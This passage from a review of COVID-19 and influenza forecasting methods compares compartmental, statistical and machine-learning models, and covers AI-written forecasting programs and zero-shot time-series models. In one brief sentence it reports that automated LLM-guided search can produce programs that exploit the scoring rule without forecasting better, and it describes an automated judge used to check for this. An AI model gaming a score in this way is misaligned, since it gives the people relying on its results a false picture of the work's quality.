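One week ahead, no group beat the constant model on average. For the first few weeks, non-mechanistic models did better than compartmental models without resetting. The two groups were level at four weeks, and the compartmental models did better after that. Models with resetting had the lowest error of the three groups at every horizon.

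An error in growth compounds over time while an error in the starting level does not, which may explain the change. Suppose deaths stay flat. A model that starts 20% too high but correctly forecasts no growth is 20% too high at every horizon. A model that starts at the right level but forecasts growth of 5% a week is 5% too high after one week, 22% after four and 63% after ten. A statistical model fitted closely to recent counts usually starts near the right level. A compartmental model that simulates the whole epidemic from its beginning can drift away from the data, and resetting it corrects this. Over several months, the starting level matters less than whether the model has a good basis for forecasting that growth will slow or reverse.

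Rahmandad and colleagues add that transmission equations rule out many implausible futures, while a flexible model can fit past data very well and still extrapolate badly. They found some evidence that compartmental models gained more when deaths changed direction before the target date, but call it "at best indicative".

Only about half a dozen models in the regression used resetting, so one or two good teams could account for much of that group's advantage. The published standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, but they may be too small because they come from thousands of forecasts by the same few models. The random effects in the European study were meant to address this problem. About half of the teams stopped at four weeks, so the number of forecasts in the regression falls from 80,676 at four weeks to 38,180 at five. Some of the difference in results between short and long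 horizons may therefore reflect which teams remained.

Even among forecasts for the same place and date, the kind of model explained no more than 2% of the variation in error. A regression like this can't establish causes, as another result in the appendix illustrates. Among teams outside universities, models with detailed documentation had about 20% more error one week ahead than models without it. Writing documentation is unlikely to make a forecast worse, so these models must have differed in other ways. Models with transmission equations or resetting could also have differed in other ways, and Rahmandad and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses to test.

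### A small model with a behavioural response

To test them, they built SEIRb, an ordinary SEIR model in which people become more careful as deaths rise. The transmission rate is

β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf′)^γ

where w is the effect of the weather, f′ is the death rate as people perceive it, and α and γ determine how strongly people respond. (This γ isn't the recovery rate in the SIR equations.) Perceived deaths follow reported deaths with a delay, which can be longer when deaths are falling, since people may give up precautions slowly.

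Suppose that R0 is 3, nearly everyone is susceptible, the weather has no effect, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, with f′ measured in deaths per million people a day. Rt is then 3 when people perceive no risk, 1.5 when f′ is two, 1 when it is four and 0.6 when it is eight. Deaths therefore tend to return to about four per million a day. Because people respond late, deaths first overshoot that level and then fall below it, which produces waves even without a new variant or a change in the weather.

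This may also explain why the constant model is hard to beat. If people relax when deaths are low and take care when deaths are high, Rt keeps returning to 1, the value at which deaths stay level. A forecast of no change then captures part of the effect of human behaviour, even though the model doesn't represent behaviour explicitly.

Rahmandad and colleagues fitted SEIRb separately to 53 states and territories on 46 dates and forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. They then removed one feature at a time:

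- Without the behavioural response, the model did much worse than the median of the Hub's models, and worse than most individual models.
- Without resetting, it did worse at short horizons, but resetting made little difference beyond eight weeks.
- Without the weather, it lost accuracy mainly at longer horizons.

The full model ranked in the top ten at short horizons and second beyond five weeks. IHME's model and YYG-ParamSearch produced the best long-range forecasts in the Hub. Both were compartmental models that also made assumptions about how policy or behaviour would change.

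This experiment is better evidence about individual features than the regression, and the two disagree about resetting at long horizons. In the regression, compartmental models with resetting still had about 11% less error than those without it at 10 and 12 weeks, and 20% less at 14 weeks. In SEIRb, resetting had no notable benefit at those horizons. The resetting group's long-range advantage therefore probably came from something else, such as the assumptions about behaviour in IHME's and YYG's models.

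The experiment also shows that transmission equations alone aren't enough for a good long-range forecast, since SEIRb did badly without its behavioural response even though it still had all the SEIR equations. The researchers didn't test a statistical model with a similar response to deaths, so the experiment can't show how much the SEIR equations contributed.

SEIRb's ranking deserves more caution because, as the researchers acknowledge, they built the model after they knew that deaths had come in waves. The weather index was public from May 2020, but they strengthened its effect because other modelling had found it too weak, and hindsight may have influenced that choice. Their data also end before vaccination and the Delta variant changed the course of deaths, and they tested only central forecasts.

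Other long-range comparisons point to the same weakness in simple compartmental models. *Accurate long-range forecasting of COVID-19 mortality in the USA* presents a machine-learning model that forecasts up to ten weeks ahead. It argues that SEIR models with fixed parameters are reasonable for about a week but not for four weeks or more, because weather and contact between people change. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compares eight multi-country models. For models released in July 2020, the median error rose from 1.8% at one week to 24.6% at twelve. An IHME SEIR model had the lowest global error at twelve weeks, 23.7%, while Imperial College London's model, which also represents transmission, had an error of 98.8%.

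## Machine-learning models in the Hub and in later hubs

A few machine-learning models did very well in the original Hub, although they had only months of data to learn from. Developers have since claimed large advantages for newer models. By 2026 hubs were also receiving forecasts from programs written by an AI system and from general-purpose models not trained on the disease they were forecasting. Many of the developers' claims rest on retrospective tests, so evaluating each model requires knowing whether its forecasts were live and which data its developers used.

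### Three learned models from the original Hub

GT-DeepCOVID, from Georgia Tech, was among the better death models in the Hub, but its forecasts were overconfident, like those of the other leading death models. *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* (Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh, 2021) describes it as the first published deep-learning model for US COVID-19 data. The model fed each state's cases, deaths and hospitalizations into a multilayer perceptron, the basic kind of neural network.

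LNQ-ens1, a hand-weighted mix of boosted trees and a neural network, was the leading case model. Lopez and colleagues found that only LNQ-ens1 and the Hub's ensemble matched or beat the baseline in every state and territory they studied. Most models did worse against the baseline in small places than in large ones, but LNQ-ens1 beat it at the national, state and county levels. Its 95% intervals were close to the right width, but its 50% intervals, like every other team's, were too narrow and contained at most 36% of outcomes.

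QJHong was a mixture of methods. Mehta and Hong (2023), in *QJHong Model for Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the United States*, used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, to predict the reproduction number R. The inputs were Google's mobility data, weather, vaccination, the recent state of the epidemic, and R itself 15, 30 and 60 days earlier. Future cases followed from R. For deaths they dropped machine learning, because they found a simple formula more accurate:

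deaths on day t = sum over earlier days s of γ × cases on day s × λ × exp(−λ(t − s))

Here γ is the share of cases that end in death and λ determines how quickly the deaths follow. Suppose 10,000 people test positive on one day, γ is 1% and λ is 0.05. The formula gives nearly 100 deaths in total, with about five on the next day and half as many per day two weeks later. Mehta and Hong fitted both numbers to past data and let γ rise or fall exponentially over the forecast period. They describe only central forecasts and give no method for calculating quantiles.

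Three outside evaluations, by Youyang Gu, Steve McConnell and Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, ranked QJHong near the top for national deaths. Gu and McConnell ran Hub models themselves. Gu's evaluation placed QJHong first by weekly rank and in the top three by size of error, and McConnell's placed it second. These are good results for live forecasts, but they cover only national deaths and don't measure how well the model forecast deaths in individual states or estimated uncertainty.

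### Learning from scarce and changing data

A network trained on state data in the first winter had only about eight months of history to learn from. *County augmented transformer for COVID-19 state hospitalizations prediction* (Er, Yang and Zhao, 2023) illustrates this limit. Er, Yang and Zhao trained a transformer, a neural network that calculates how much each time step should influence the others. It used the past seven days of cases, deaths and hospitalizations, along with median household income, to produce 23 quantiles for each of the next four weeks.

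One version of the network was trained on state data alone and another on both state and county data. For January to March 2021, the state-only version's one-week forecasts were off by 525 hospitalizations on average, almost three times the error of 188 from simply repeating the latest week's figure. The version with county data had an average error of 166.

Adding county data improved one-week-ahead forecasts in all four test periods. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the state-only version was better in the first two periods and worse in the last two. One possible reason county data helped less consistently at four weeks is that counties in the same wave add few new examples of turning points.

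Old data can also stop being relevant. Mehta and Hong describe how the main influences on cases shifted from mobility during lockdown to weather, new variants and vaccination. They expected their model to improve the longer a variant circulated, which means it would be least reliable when a new one took over.

Revisions cause a subtler problem. If a state's latest count usually rises by 10% once late reports arrive, a model trained on completed data will treat the low first figure as a slowdown, because its training data included no incomplete weeks. This probably wasn't the main problem for case forecasts in 2020 and 2021, since Lopez and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated their analysis of epidemic phases without the weeks whose counts had changed. Revisions mattered a great deal for hospital admissions in later seasons.

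### Claims to have beaten the Hub

The claim for MIT-LCP was the most modest, and live forecasts supported it. The model used boosted trees to forecast deaths, with recent cases and deaths, testing, mobility and county demographics as inputs. Over 22 weeks from November 2020 to April 2021, its median error for national deaths was about 15%, lower than four of the five SEIR models in the comparison. But a ridge regression, UMich-RidgeTfReg, did at least as well nationally, and UMass-MechBayes was more accurate at the state level at every horizon. The comparison covered seven selected Hub models and left out the ensemble, so it doesn't show that MIT-LCP beat the Hub as a whole.

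Lucas and colleagues claimed that their model, COVID-LSTM, beat the ensemble at forecasting county cases. It uses a long short-term memory network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Its ten inputs are two measures of cases, two of temperature, and six from Facebook data on people's movements and on social ties between counties. In a retrospective test over 17 weeks, from the end of October 2020 to February 2021, its average error was about 50 cases per county lower than the ensemble's.

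Lucas and colleagues trained COVID-LSTM only on weeks before each forecast, but the counts for those weeks may still include revisions made after live teams had submitted their forecasts. Their claim that it was the first model to be more accurate than the ensemble is doubtful, because LNQ-ens1 was forecasting live that winter and had a better overall record than the ensemble by most of Lopez and colleagues' measures.

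The county-augmented transformer provides an unusually clear check on how much a retrospective test can flatter a model. Er and colleagues report that it outperformed the Hub's ensembles and baseline in all four test periods of 2021. Their tables also include their own naive forecast, which repeats the latest weekly total. The Hub's baseline followed nearly the same rule, but live. These are the average errors one week ahead:

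| Forecast dates in 2021 | Transformer | Er and colleagues' naive forecast | Hub's baseline | Hub's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 161 | 191 | 230 | 202 |
| March–May | 68 | 82 | 126 | 92 |
| May–July | 88 | 117 | 147 | 133 |
| August–December | 145 | 202 | 259 | 214 |

The naive forecast had 17% to 35% less error than the Hub's baseline and beat the ensemble in every period. Better modelling can't explain this, because the naive forecast only repeats the last number. The most likely reasons are fresher or more complete data and differences in how daily forecasts add up to weekly totals, and either would have helped the transformer too.

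The naive forecast is therefore the fairer comparison. One week ahead, the transformer's error was 16% to 28% lower than the naive forecast's. Four weeks ahead, its error was lower in three periods but 7% higher from March to May. It still ranked first in that period by average error over the four horizons, but by a margin of less than 1%.

### Programs written by an AI system

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system from Google researchers that automates model design by using a large language model to write forecasting programs. The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the measure of success. It writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the language model rewrites it to improve the score.

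ERA keeps every version and has to decide which one to rewrite next. It picks the program with the highest value of

rank score + c × (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

where n is the number of programs so far, c is a constant, and visits count how often the search has built on a program. The first term favours programs that already rank highly. The second favours those that the search has neglected, so that it can return to an earlier idea when the current one stops improving. Scores usually levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

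For the COVID-19 test, Aygün and colleagues used the current Hub's hospital admission targets for 52 states and territories in 2024–25. For each forecasting period, ERA wrote programs and chose the one that did best over the previous six weeks. The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the Hub's ensemble. The test was retrospective and used data as they stood on 1 May 2025.

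In a second experiment, Aygün and colleagues explored which modelling ideas work by having ERA rebuild eight of the Hub's models from short public descriptions. Six of the rebuilt versions scored better than the originals. The researchers then had ERA combine pairs of models, and 11 of the 26 hybrids beat both of the models they combined. In all, 14 programs, including some based on ideas from two other AI research tools, outperformed the Hub's ensemble, though this comparison covered only three forecast dates.

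Ten of the 14 were hybrids, and two simple statistical models turned up in them most often. One was UMass-ar6_pooled, an autoregression. The other was CMU-climate_baseline, the seasonal model that scored far worse than the ensemble on its own. Successful pairings included:

- the autoregression with CEPH-Rtrend_covid, a model built on the renewal equation, which joined a theory of transmission to a quick response to recent data;
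- the seasonal model with UMass-gbqr, which uses boosted trees, so that the trees had to learn only the departures from the usual seasonal pattern.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined the main result using the Google team's own forecasts. They grouped the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last count available to live forecasters later changed. A ratio of 1 in this table means that ERA and the Hub's ensemble had the same average WIS, and lower values favour ERA:

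| Later revision of the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data were hardly revised, ERA had no advantage. The nine state-weeks with the largest absolute revisions produced a fifth of the total difference. In those nine, the ensemble's average WIS was 189 and ERA's was 88, because the live teams had started from badly wrong counts and ERA from corrected ones. Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains nearly all of the 11% gain. Matching the ensemble is still impressive for a program that no epidemiologist wrote, but the test doesn't show that ERA was better.

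Live forecasts have since provided stronger evidence. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised system that forecast influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in the US hubs for the 2025–26 season. The system combined several AI-written models instead of choosing one. The combination consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles, even for RSV, for which the system had little past data. This was a clear improvement on 2024–25, when a Google entry did slightly worse than the baseline in a comparison of shared COVID-19 forecasts.

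Google Research (2026) reported in April that its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant on the project and a co-author of the paper. There is little room for bias, though, because the forecasts were submitted before the outcomes were known and the scoring formula is public.

Martinson and colleagues also identified a risk that programs produced by automated search may exploit the score without forecasting better. Scoring on the log scale prevented this in their tests. An automated judge checked whether programs meant to follow an epidemiological theory did so. Without such a check, a search could gradually remove the epidemiology from a program that is still labelled a compartmental model.

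### General-purpose models and RespiCast

Zero-shot forecasting means applying a model to a series without first training it on that series or task. The model still receives the recent history as input, but its parameters do not change. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from Amazon, with 120 million parameters. It was trained on a large collection of real and artificial time series and produces quantiles directly.

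Chronos-2 can also take several related series as input together. Given recent figures for many European countries, it can use a rise in one country to adjust the forecast for another. Ansari and colleagues call this in-context learning, because the model infers the relationship from its input without further training.

Chronos-2 entered live forecasting through RespiCast, the respiratory disease hub that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched in 2023. Contributors forecast, among other things, the incidence of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection one to four weeks ahead. According to ECDC's *Community* page, Abdul Fatir Ansari submits Chronos-2 forecasts in a personal capacity, using the model zero-shot and letting it share information between countries. The other entries range from ARIMA and SEIR models to neural networks trained for the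 task, including one trained on ten years of Italian data on influenza-like illness.

Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with RespiCast's ensemble in 31 countries, over 67 forecast windows from October 2024 to January 2026. Chronos-2 was competitive with the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons, and its forecasts improved further when it processed the countries' data together. This is a strong result for a model with no built-in description of how infections spread. However, Chronos-2 first appeared in October 2025, so most of the comparison must be retrospective, and Bracher and Funk's warning about revised data applies to it. The windows also overlap, so they provide much less independent evidence than 67 separate windows would.

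RespiCast's own results don't yet show which type of model forecasts best. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the winters of 2023/24 and 2024/25, before Chronos-2 existed. In most countries and rounds, the ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models, though its intervals tended to be too narrow. The headline results are for the ensemble and don't rank individual models or types of model.

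Tests on other data are broadly encouraging. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining helped most at longer horizons for US influenza, which fits the Chronos-2 result. Methods adapted from language models did worse. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five pretrained models on diseases including RSV, chickenpox and dengue, and reported strong short-term accuracy.

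### Whether the categories still separate anything useful

*A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight* reviews ten seasons of CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. Statistical models generally did better than both mechanistic and machine-learning models from 2014/15 to 2019/20, when the target was influenza-like illness. There was no consistent difference from 2021/22 to 2024/25, when the target was hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast better, which suggests that experience also matters.

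The categories have also become harder to apply. QJHong's developers call it a machine-learning model, but its trees predict R, so it is semi-mechanistic under the definitions used here. Much of the artificial data used to train Chronos-2 came from autoregressions, exponential smoothing and Gaussian processes, all standard statistical methods.

Other machine-learning models use the output of epidemic models as data. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, trained a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, partly on influenza epidemics simulated by other groups' models. CDC (2026) listed their model, InfluPaint, among its live flu forecasts that May, alongside Google's entry. *Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* (2022) uses the forecasts of several mechanistic models as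 inputs to decision trees. The developers ran the model live in 2022 and report that it beat the FluSight ensemble.

*Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* measured how much each part of a hybrid flu model contributed to its accuracy. Learning from past seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding data on emergency department visits improved it by a further 5.3%, while extra biological detail improved it little or not at all. A simplified version of the model ranked among the top performers in the 2025–26 flu challenge. These results come from one model of flu, which has many past seasons to learn from, so they can't show what would have worked for COVID-19 in April 2020.

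The old distinction is still useful for a new disease, because a neural network trained from scratch on a few months of counts may do worse than a forecast that repeats the last count, as the state-only transformer did. Pretraining weakens the distinction even in this case, because the network then learns mostly from other series.

Knowing what data a model was trained on, when its training ended and whether each forecast used the counts available that day helps more in judging its accuracy than knowing whether it is labelled "statistical" or "machine learning". A network trained in 2025 and tested on the winter of 2024–25 might have had those outcomes in its training data, and a reader could not tell this from either label.

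## Why few teams used statistical models

Nobody seems to have surveyed the Hub's teams about why they chose their methods, and the short model descriptions the Hub required left little room for reasons. The evidence comes from a few developers' papers, critics, and comparisons of what different groups did.

Writers have attributed the small number of teams using statistical models to the long history of compartmental models, the questions governments asked, the shortage of past data, the kinds of people who took part, and the poor early forecasts of one famous statistical model. A good explanation should also apply outside the Hub, because statistical models made up a similar share of the models in published COVID-19 research.

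### A century of compartmental models

Ronald Ross, the British doctor who showed that mosquitoes transmit malaria, was one of the first people to describe epidemics with equations. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) traces compartmental models to a paper he published in 1916. In 1927, William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the theory that became the SIR model. In the general form of their theory, a person's infectiousness depends on the time since infection, as in the renewal equation. The SIR equations are the special case in which infectious people transmit and recover at constant rates.

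Kermack and McKendrick wanted to explain why epidemics end while many people are still uninfected. They compared their equations with deaths from the 1905–06 plague outbreak in Bombay, which had ended two decades earlier. Sudhakar and colleagues think that compartmental models began as a way to describe epidemics that were already over, and that using them for live forecasts partly explains their failures during COVID-19.

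Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that so many researchers used SIR models anyway because the models are simple, popular among academics and part of epidemiologists' training. They cite a review of COVID-19 forecasting models rather than interviews with modellers, so their explanation is an informed opinion about the field, not a finding about the Hub's teams.

Training can't fully explain why teams chose compartmental models, because people outside epidemiology chose them too. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman and a US Army engineering centre each entered one, and Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist, built YYG-ParamSearch around SEIR equations. By 2020, anyone looking up how to model an epidemic would probably have found the SIR model first.

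Ready-made code is a weaker explanation, because free software existed for both compartmental and time-series models. An autoregression takes a few lines in a standard statistical package, whereas an SEIR model also needs assumptions about delays, reporting and transmission. If teams had chosen models mainly for convenience, statistical models should have been more common.

SEIR models made up the majority of the Hub's early models, but their share later fell. This could have happened because teams started with the method they knew best, or because data were scarce in spring 2020. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

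### R0 as a public number

R0 came to epidemiology from demography, where it means the average number of daughters born to a woman over her lifetime. George Macdonald applied the idea to malaria in the 1950s, and it later became standard in teaching the SIR model. Sudhakar and colleagues write that it was closely watched and debated during the pandemic. In Britain, the government's public briefings regularly included Rt.

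R appealed partly because it is a single number with an obvious threshold at 1. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the public and policymakers often wanted one number from modellers and saw wide ranges as evasive. It gives the example of epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch's early estimate that 40–70% of the world's population might catch the virus if nobody tried to stop it, which he later revised to 20–60%.

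Modellers may have preferred equations that contain R if officials and journalists kept asking for it, but there are good reasons to doubt that this mattered much. The SIR model includes R0, while an autoregression has no parameter with that meaning. However, no Hub team is known to have cited demand for R as a reason for its choice of model, and the Hub never collected forecasts of R0 or Rt. A statistical forecaster who needed Rt could also calculate it from the growth rate and an assumed generation interval. Andrew Harvey and Paul Kattuman, who study time series at Cambridge, did something similar when they derived estimates of R from fitted growth curves.

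News coverage of R0 in March 2020 may have indirectly led some teams to choose compartmental models over statistical ones, because it introduced many people to part of the theory behind the SIR model.

### The Austin forecasts

Sudhakar and colleagues criticized the default method most directly. They studied forecasts from the UT COVID-19 Modeling Consortium at their own university, the University of Texas at Austin. The consortium's work influenced Austin's system of staged restrictions.

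They compared 246 sets of forecasts, made between August 2020 and April 2022, with the actual numbers of hospitalizations, intensive care patients and deaths up to 20 days later. They called a day "rising" if the average daily percentage change over the previous 14 days was above zero, and "falling" otherwise. Then they fitted this equation for each outcome at 1, 5, 10 and 20 days ahead:

forecast error = η + θ × (1 if rising, 0 if falling)

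The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so η is the average error in falling periods and θ is how much higher the average error is in rising periods.

All 12 estimates of θ were positive, and the differences were clearest at 10 and 20 days. In one of the regressions for hospitalizations, θ was about 126. The median forecast was too high for hospitalizations and for intensive care patients, especially 15 to 20 days ahead. The bias for deaths was weaker.

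The overshooting looks real, but the regressions probably overstate how certain it is, because their standard errors treat the forecasts as independent. The group issued a forecast every two or three days on average, and Sudhakar and colleagues followed each one for 20 days, so one missed peak could spoil many forecasts in a row.

A larger problem is that Sudhakar and colleagues did not run a statistical model on the same data. The Austin results therefore show that one group's forecasts were biased, but not that a statistical model would have done better. An autoregression that carries growth forward also overshoots at peaks, as Prophet did in Banholzer and colleagues' six states. Sudhakar and colleagues nonetheless extend their conclusions to all compartmental models built from differential equations. This is hard to reconcile with the Hub's death forecasts, where the most accurate individual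 model was compartmental.

Sudhakar and colleagues blame the overshooting in Austin on several assumptions, above all homogeneous mixing, the assumption that everyone in a group is equally likely to infect everyone else. Some people stay at home while others work in crowded places, and a model that ignores this can overestimate how far a disease will spread. *Modeling complex systems* similarly criticizes compartmental models because they often include the stages of a disease but omit chance and differences between people, which can affect forecasts far more. These simplifications may well explain some of the overshooting, but Sudhakar and colleagues did not test this, for example by adding more varied contact patterns and checking whether the bias shrank.

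Their account of the Texas model is also confusing because it treats a regression and a compartmental model as one system. The regression they describe models daily deaths using mobile-phone data on people's movements, and it doesn't need transmission equations. The university's early entry in the Hub, UT-Mobility, used the same kind of phone data.

Forecasting is only one use of compartmental models. CDC's *Infectious disease transmission models* explains how modellers adapt them to a particular public health question by adding compartments for vaccinated people and letting protection vary with age or fade over time. The Texas researchers used their model to help design an alert system that would keep hospitals within capacity with as few closures as possible. For that purpose, responding correctly to changes in restrictions matters more than producing exact short-term forecasts.

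A warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Reich (2021), in *The computational science of infectious disease forecasting*, points out that an outbreak forecast, unlike a weather forecast, could change what it predicts. If people in Austin became more careful because projected admissions were high, some of the overshooting would show that the warning had worked.

This is a good reason to build such a model, but not to rely on its short-term forecasts. The group published the numbers as forecasts, and a hospital that trusted them during a surge would have prepared for too many patients. A team can use SEIR equations to compare policies and a small autoregression to forecast the next two weeks.

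### What governments wanted to know

A government deciding whether to close restaurants needs an estimate of how many infections the closure would prevent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Two Approaches to Predicting the Path of the COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that making this estimate requires a structural model, which explicitly represents how the disease spreads.

A compartmental model can estimate how a closure would change the worked forecast of 20% weekly growth. With an assumed infectious period of five days, Rt is about 1.13. If the closure cuts contacts by a quarter, Rt falls to about 0.85 and cases start to shrink by 19% a week. With an assumed period of seven days, Rt falls from 1.18 to 0.89 and cases shrink by 11% a week. A plain autoregression has no term for contacts, so the forecaster can't make the same adjustment.

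Adding past closures to the regression as another input could give misleading results, because governments impose closures when cases are rising quickly. Closures and rapid growth then occur together in the data, and the regression might wrongly indicate that closing restaurants spreads the disease. The Cleveland Fed economists discuss the same problem with schools. To estimate the effect of closing schools, an official would need records from many districts, some with open schools and some with closed ones, and an assumption about why each district made its choice.

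Transmission equations let researchers estimate the effect of lockdowns, but they don't guarantee that the estimate is right. Sudhakar and colleagues recount a dispute over a well-known study by Seth Flaxman and colleagues, which attributed most of the reduction in transmission in European countries to lockdowns. Sweden was the only country in the study without a full lockdown, yet the overall effect of its measures seemed similar to that elsewhere. When the critic Philippe Lemoine reproduced the analysis, he found that this result came from a special adjustment for Sweden that was almost as large as the effect of a full lockdown.

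Government demand for models is well documented. The governor of Ohio used an Ohio State University model that combined SIR equations with a network of contacts, and officials in Austin used the Texas projections. Columbia University had five versions of its model in the Hub, with different assumptions about contact, which suggests that its team was also answering "what if" questions.

This demand's effect on the Hub is less certain, because the Hub asked for a single forecast of what would happen over the next few weeks, not a comparison of policies. Government questions can explain the mix of models only if teams built models to answer those questions and then submitted forecasts from the same models to the Hub. That seems likely, since a second model takes time to build and check, but it is an inference from the models' design, and teams are not known to have reported it.

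### Starting without past seasons

Statistical forecasters had very little data to work with when the Hub opened in April 2020, because many US states had reported COVID-19 deaths for only a few weeks. Three weekly totals give two growth rates, and therefore one example of how growth in one week relates to growth in the next. Even a simple autoregression has two coefficients, so one example isn't enough to estimate them. Daily counts and data from other states help, and by early July a state that had three weekly totals in April would have about 14 examples of its own.

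Compartmental modellers could fill gaps in the data with figures from other countries, where doctors had already estimated how long people took to develop symptoms and how many died. An SEIR model can use both figures, but the Cleveland Fed economists note that it's often unclear how to use them in a fitted curve.

Gibson and colleagues, who built UMass-MechBayes, argued that mechanistic models suit a new disease because they don't need data from past seasons. Of the explanations for why few teams used statistical models, this one has the most direct support from a Hub team.

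Influenza offers a useful comparison, because its forecasters had long records. Since 2013, teams in CDC's FluSight challenge have forecast US influenza every winter, at first using the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness. Public data for that measure go back to 1997. If a lack of history kept statistical models out of the COVID-19 Hub, they should have been more common in influenza forecasting, and they were:

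| Forecasts | Models | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, five research groups, 2010/11 to 2016/17 | 22 | 7 |
| CDC influenza challenge, 2015–16 | 14 | 5 |
| Influenza hospital admissions, 2021–22 | 21 | 3 |
| Influenza hospital admissions, 2022–23 | 16 | 3 |
| US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, up to March 2021 | 74 | About half |

The first row comes from *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019). The 2015–16 figures are from *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, and the hospital admission figures are from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. The last row uses Rahmandad and colleagues' classification.

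The count of 15 non-mechanistic models in the first row slightly overstates the contrast, because nine came from one group at Carnegie Mellon University, which had not designed all of them to stand alone. Another was the baseline, a historical average. Of the five groups, three used only statistical methods, while Columbia University and Los Alamos National Laboratory used compartmental ones.

Many of the statistical models depended heavily on data from past seasons. Some matched the current week to similar past weeks and based the forecast on what had happened next. That method could not work in April 2020 because there were no earlier COVID-19 waves to search.

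Reich and colleagues also compared the three best statistical models with the three best compartmental ones. The score is roughly the average probability that a model gave to a narrow range around the true value, so higher is better:

| Target | Statistical | Compartmental |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 0.32 | 0.30 |
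| Start of the season | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Height of the peak | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Week of the peak | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The statistical models scored slightly higher on most targets, but Reich and colleagues consider the differences too small to matter in practice. The gap at one week is also less clear than it looks, because the researchers did not count Columbia's one-week figures as mechanistic. Those figures came from a separate statistical model that used Google searches.

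Reich and colleagues suggest that mechanistic models may have been at a disadvantage because the teams had to forecast visits for flu-like illness. These visits depend on when people choose to see a doctor, how the doctor classifies their symptoms and when the clinic reports the visit, and the SIR equations don't describe any of these. Reich and colleagues also warn against using their results to predict how accurate the models would be in a pandemic, because the teams had tuned them for seasonal influenza.

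Even with long records, a model can perform worse in an unusual year. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes an ensemble of 21 models, weighted by their performance over seven past seasons. It scored 0.41 on those seasons but 0.34 in 2017–18, when influenza in some regions peaked more than 20% above any earlier level. It still beat each of its component models. In spring 2020, COVID-19 forecasters had no such track record for choosing or weighting models.

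Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) come closer to isolating the value of past seasons in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*. They started with an ordinary SIR model of influenza in France and simulated thousands of possible futures. Their new version gives more weight to the futures that resemble earlier winters. They tuned it on 25 seasons and tested it on eight others.

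The mechanistic influenza model that used data from past winters beat the one that ignored them at every horizon from one to four weeks, and its error for the timing of the peak was about a quarter as large. It also beat a seasonal autoregression, which suggests that much of the advantage of statistical influenza models came from using past seasons rather than from leaving out transmission equations. Three or four past seasons were enough to improve most forecasts. For a pandemic, Andronico and colleagues recommend a mechanistic model that ignores past seasons, because a new epidemic may look nothing like earlier ones.

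The later influenza forecasts complicate the argument that short data records discouraged statistical models. In the 2021–22 season, CDC changed the target to hospital admissions with confirmed influenza, which hospitals did not have to report until February 2022, so teams had a very short record of the quantity they were forecasting. Yet the study labeled 11 of the 21 models as purely statistical, although four were versions of one team's model. The most accurate was CMU-TimeSeries, a small autoregression, with a relative WIS of 0.74.

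These teams used statistical models despite a short record, although they knew far more about influenza than anyone knew about COVID-19 in April 2020 and had practised on COVID-19 for over a year. A shortage of data is a good explanation for the SEIR majority in the Hub's first months, but not for why that majority was still strong a year later.

### Who took part

Some economists and statisticians thought public health agencies had overlooked them. Sudhakar and colleagues urged epidemiologists to adopt methods from economics, statistics and machine learning. In Britain, where SEIR models dominated the scientific advice to government, critics argued that the advisory committee should have included more econometricians, who specialize in statistical models of economic data. Some epidemiologists objected that outsiders were modelling the pandemic without knowing what a century of research had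 already established.

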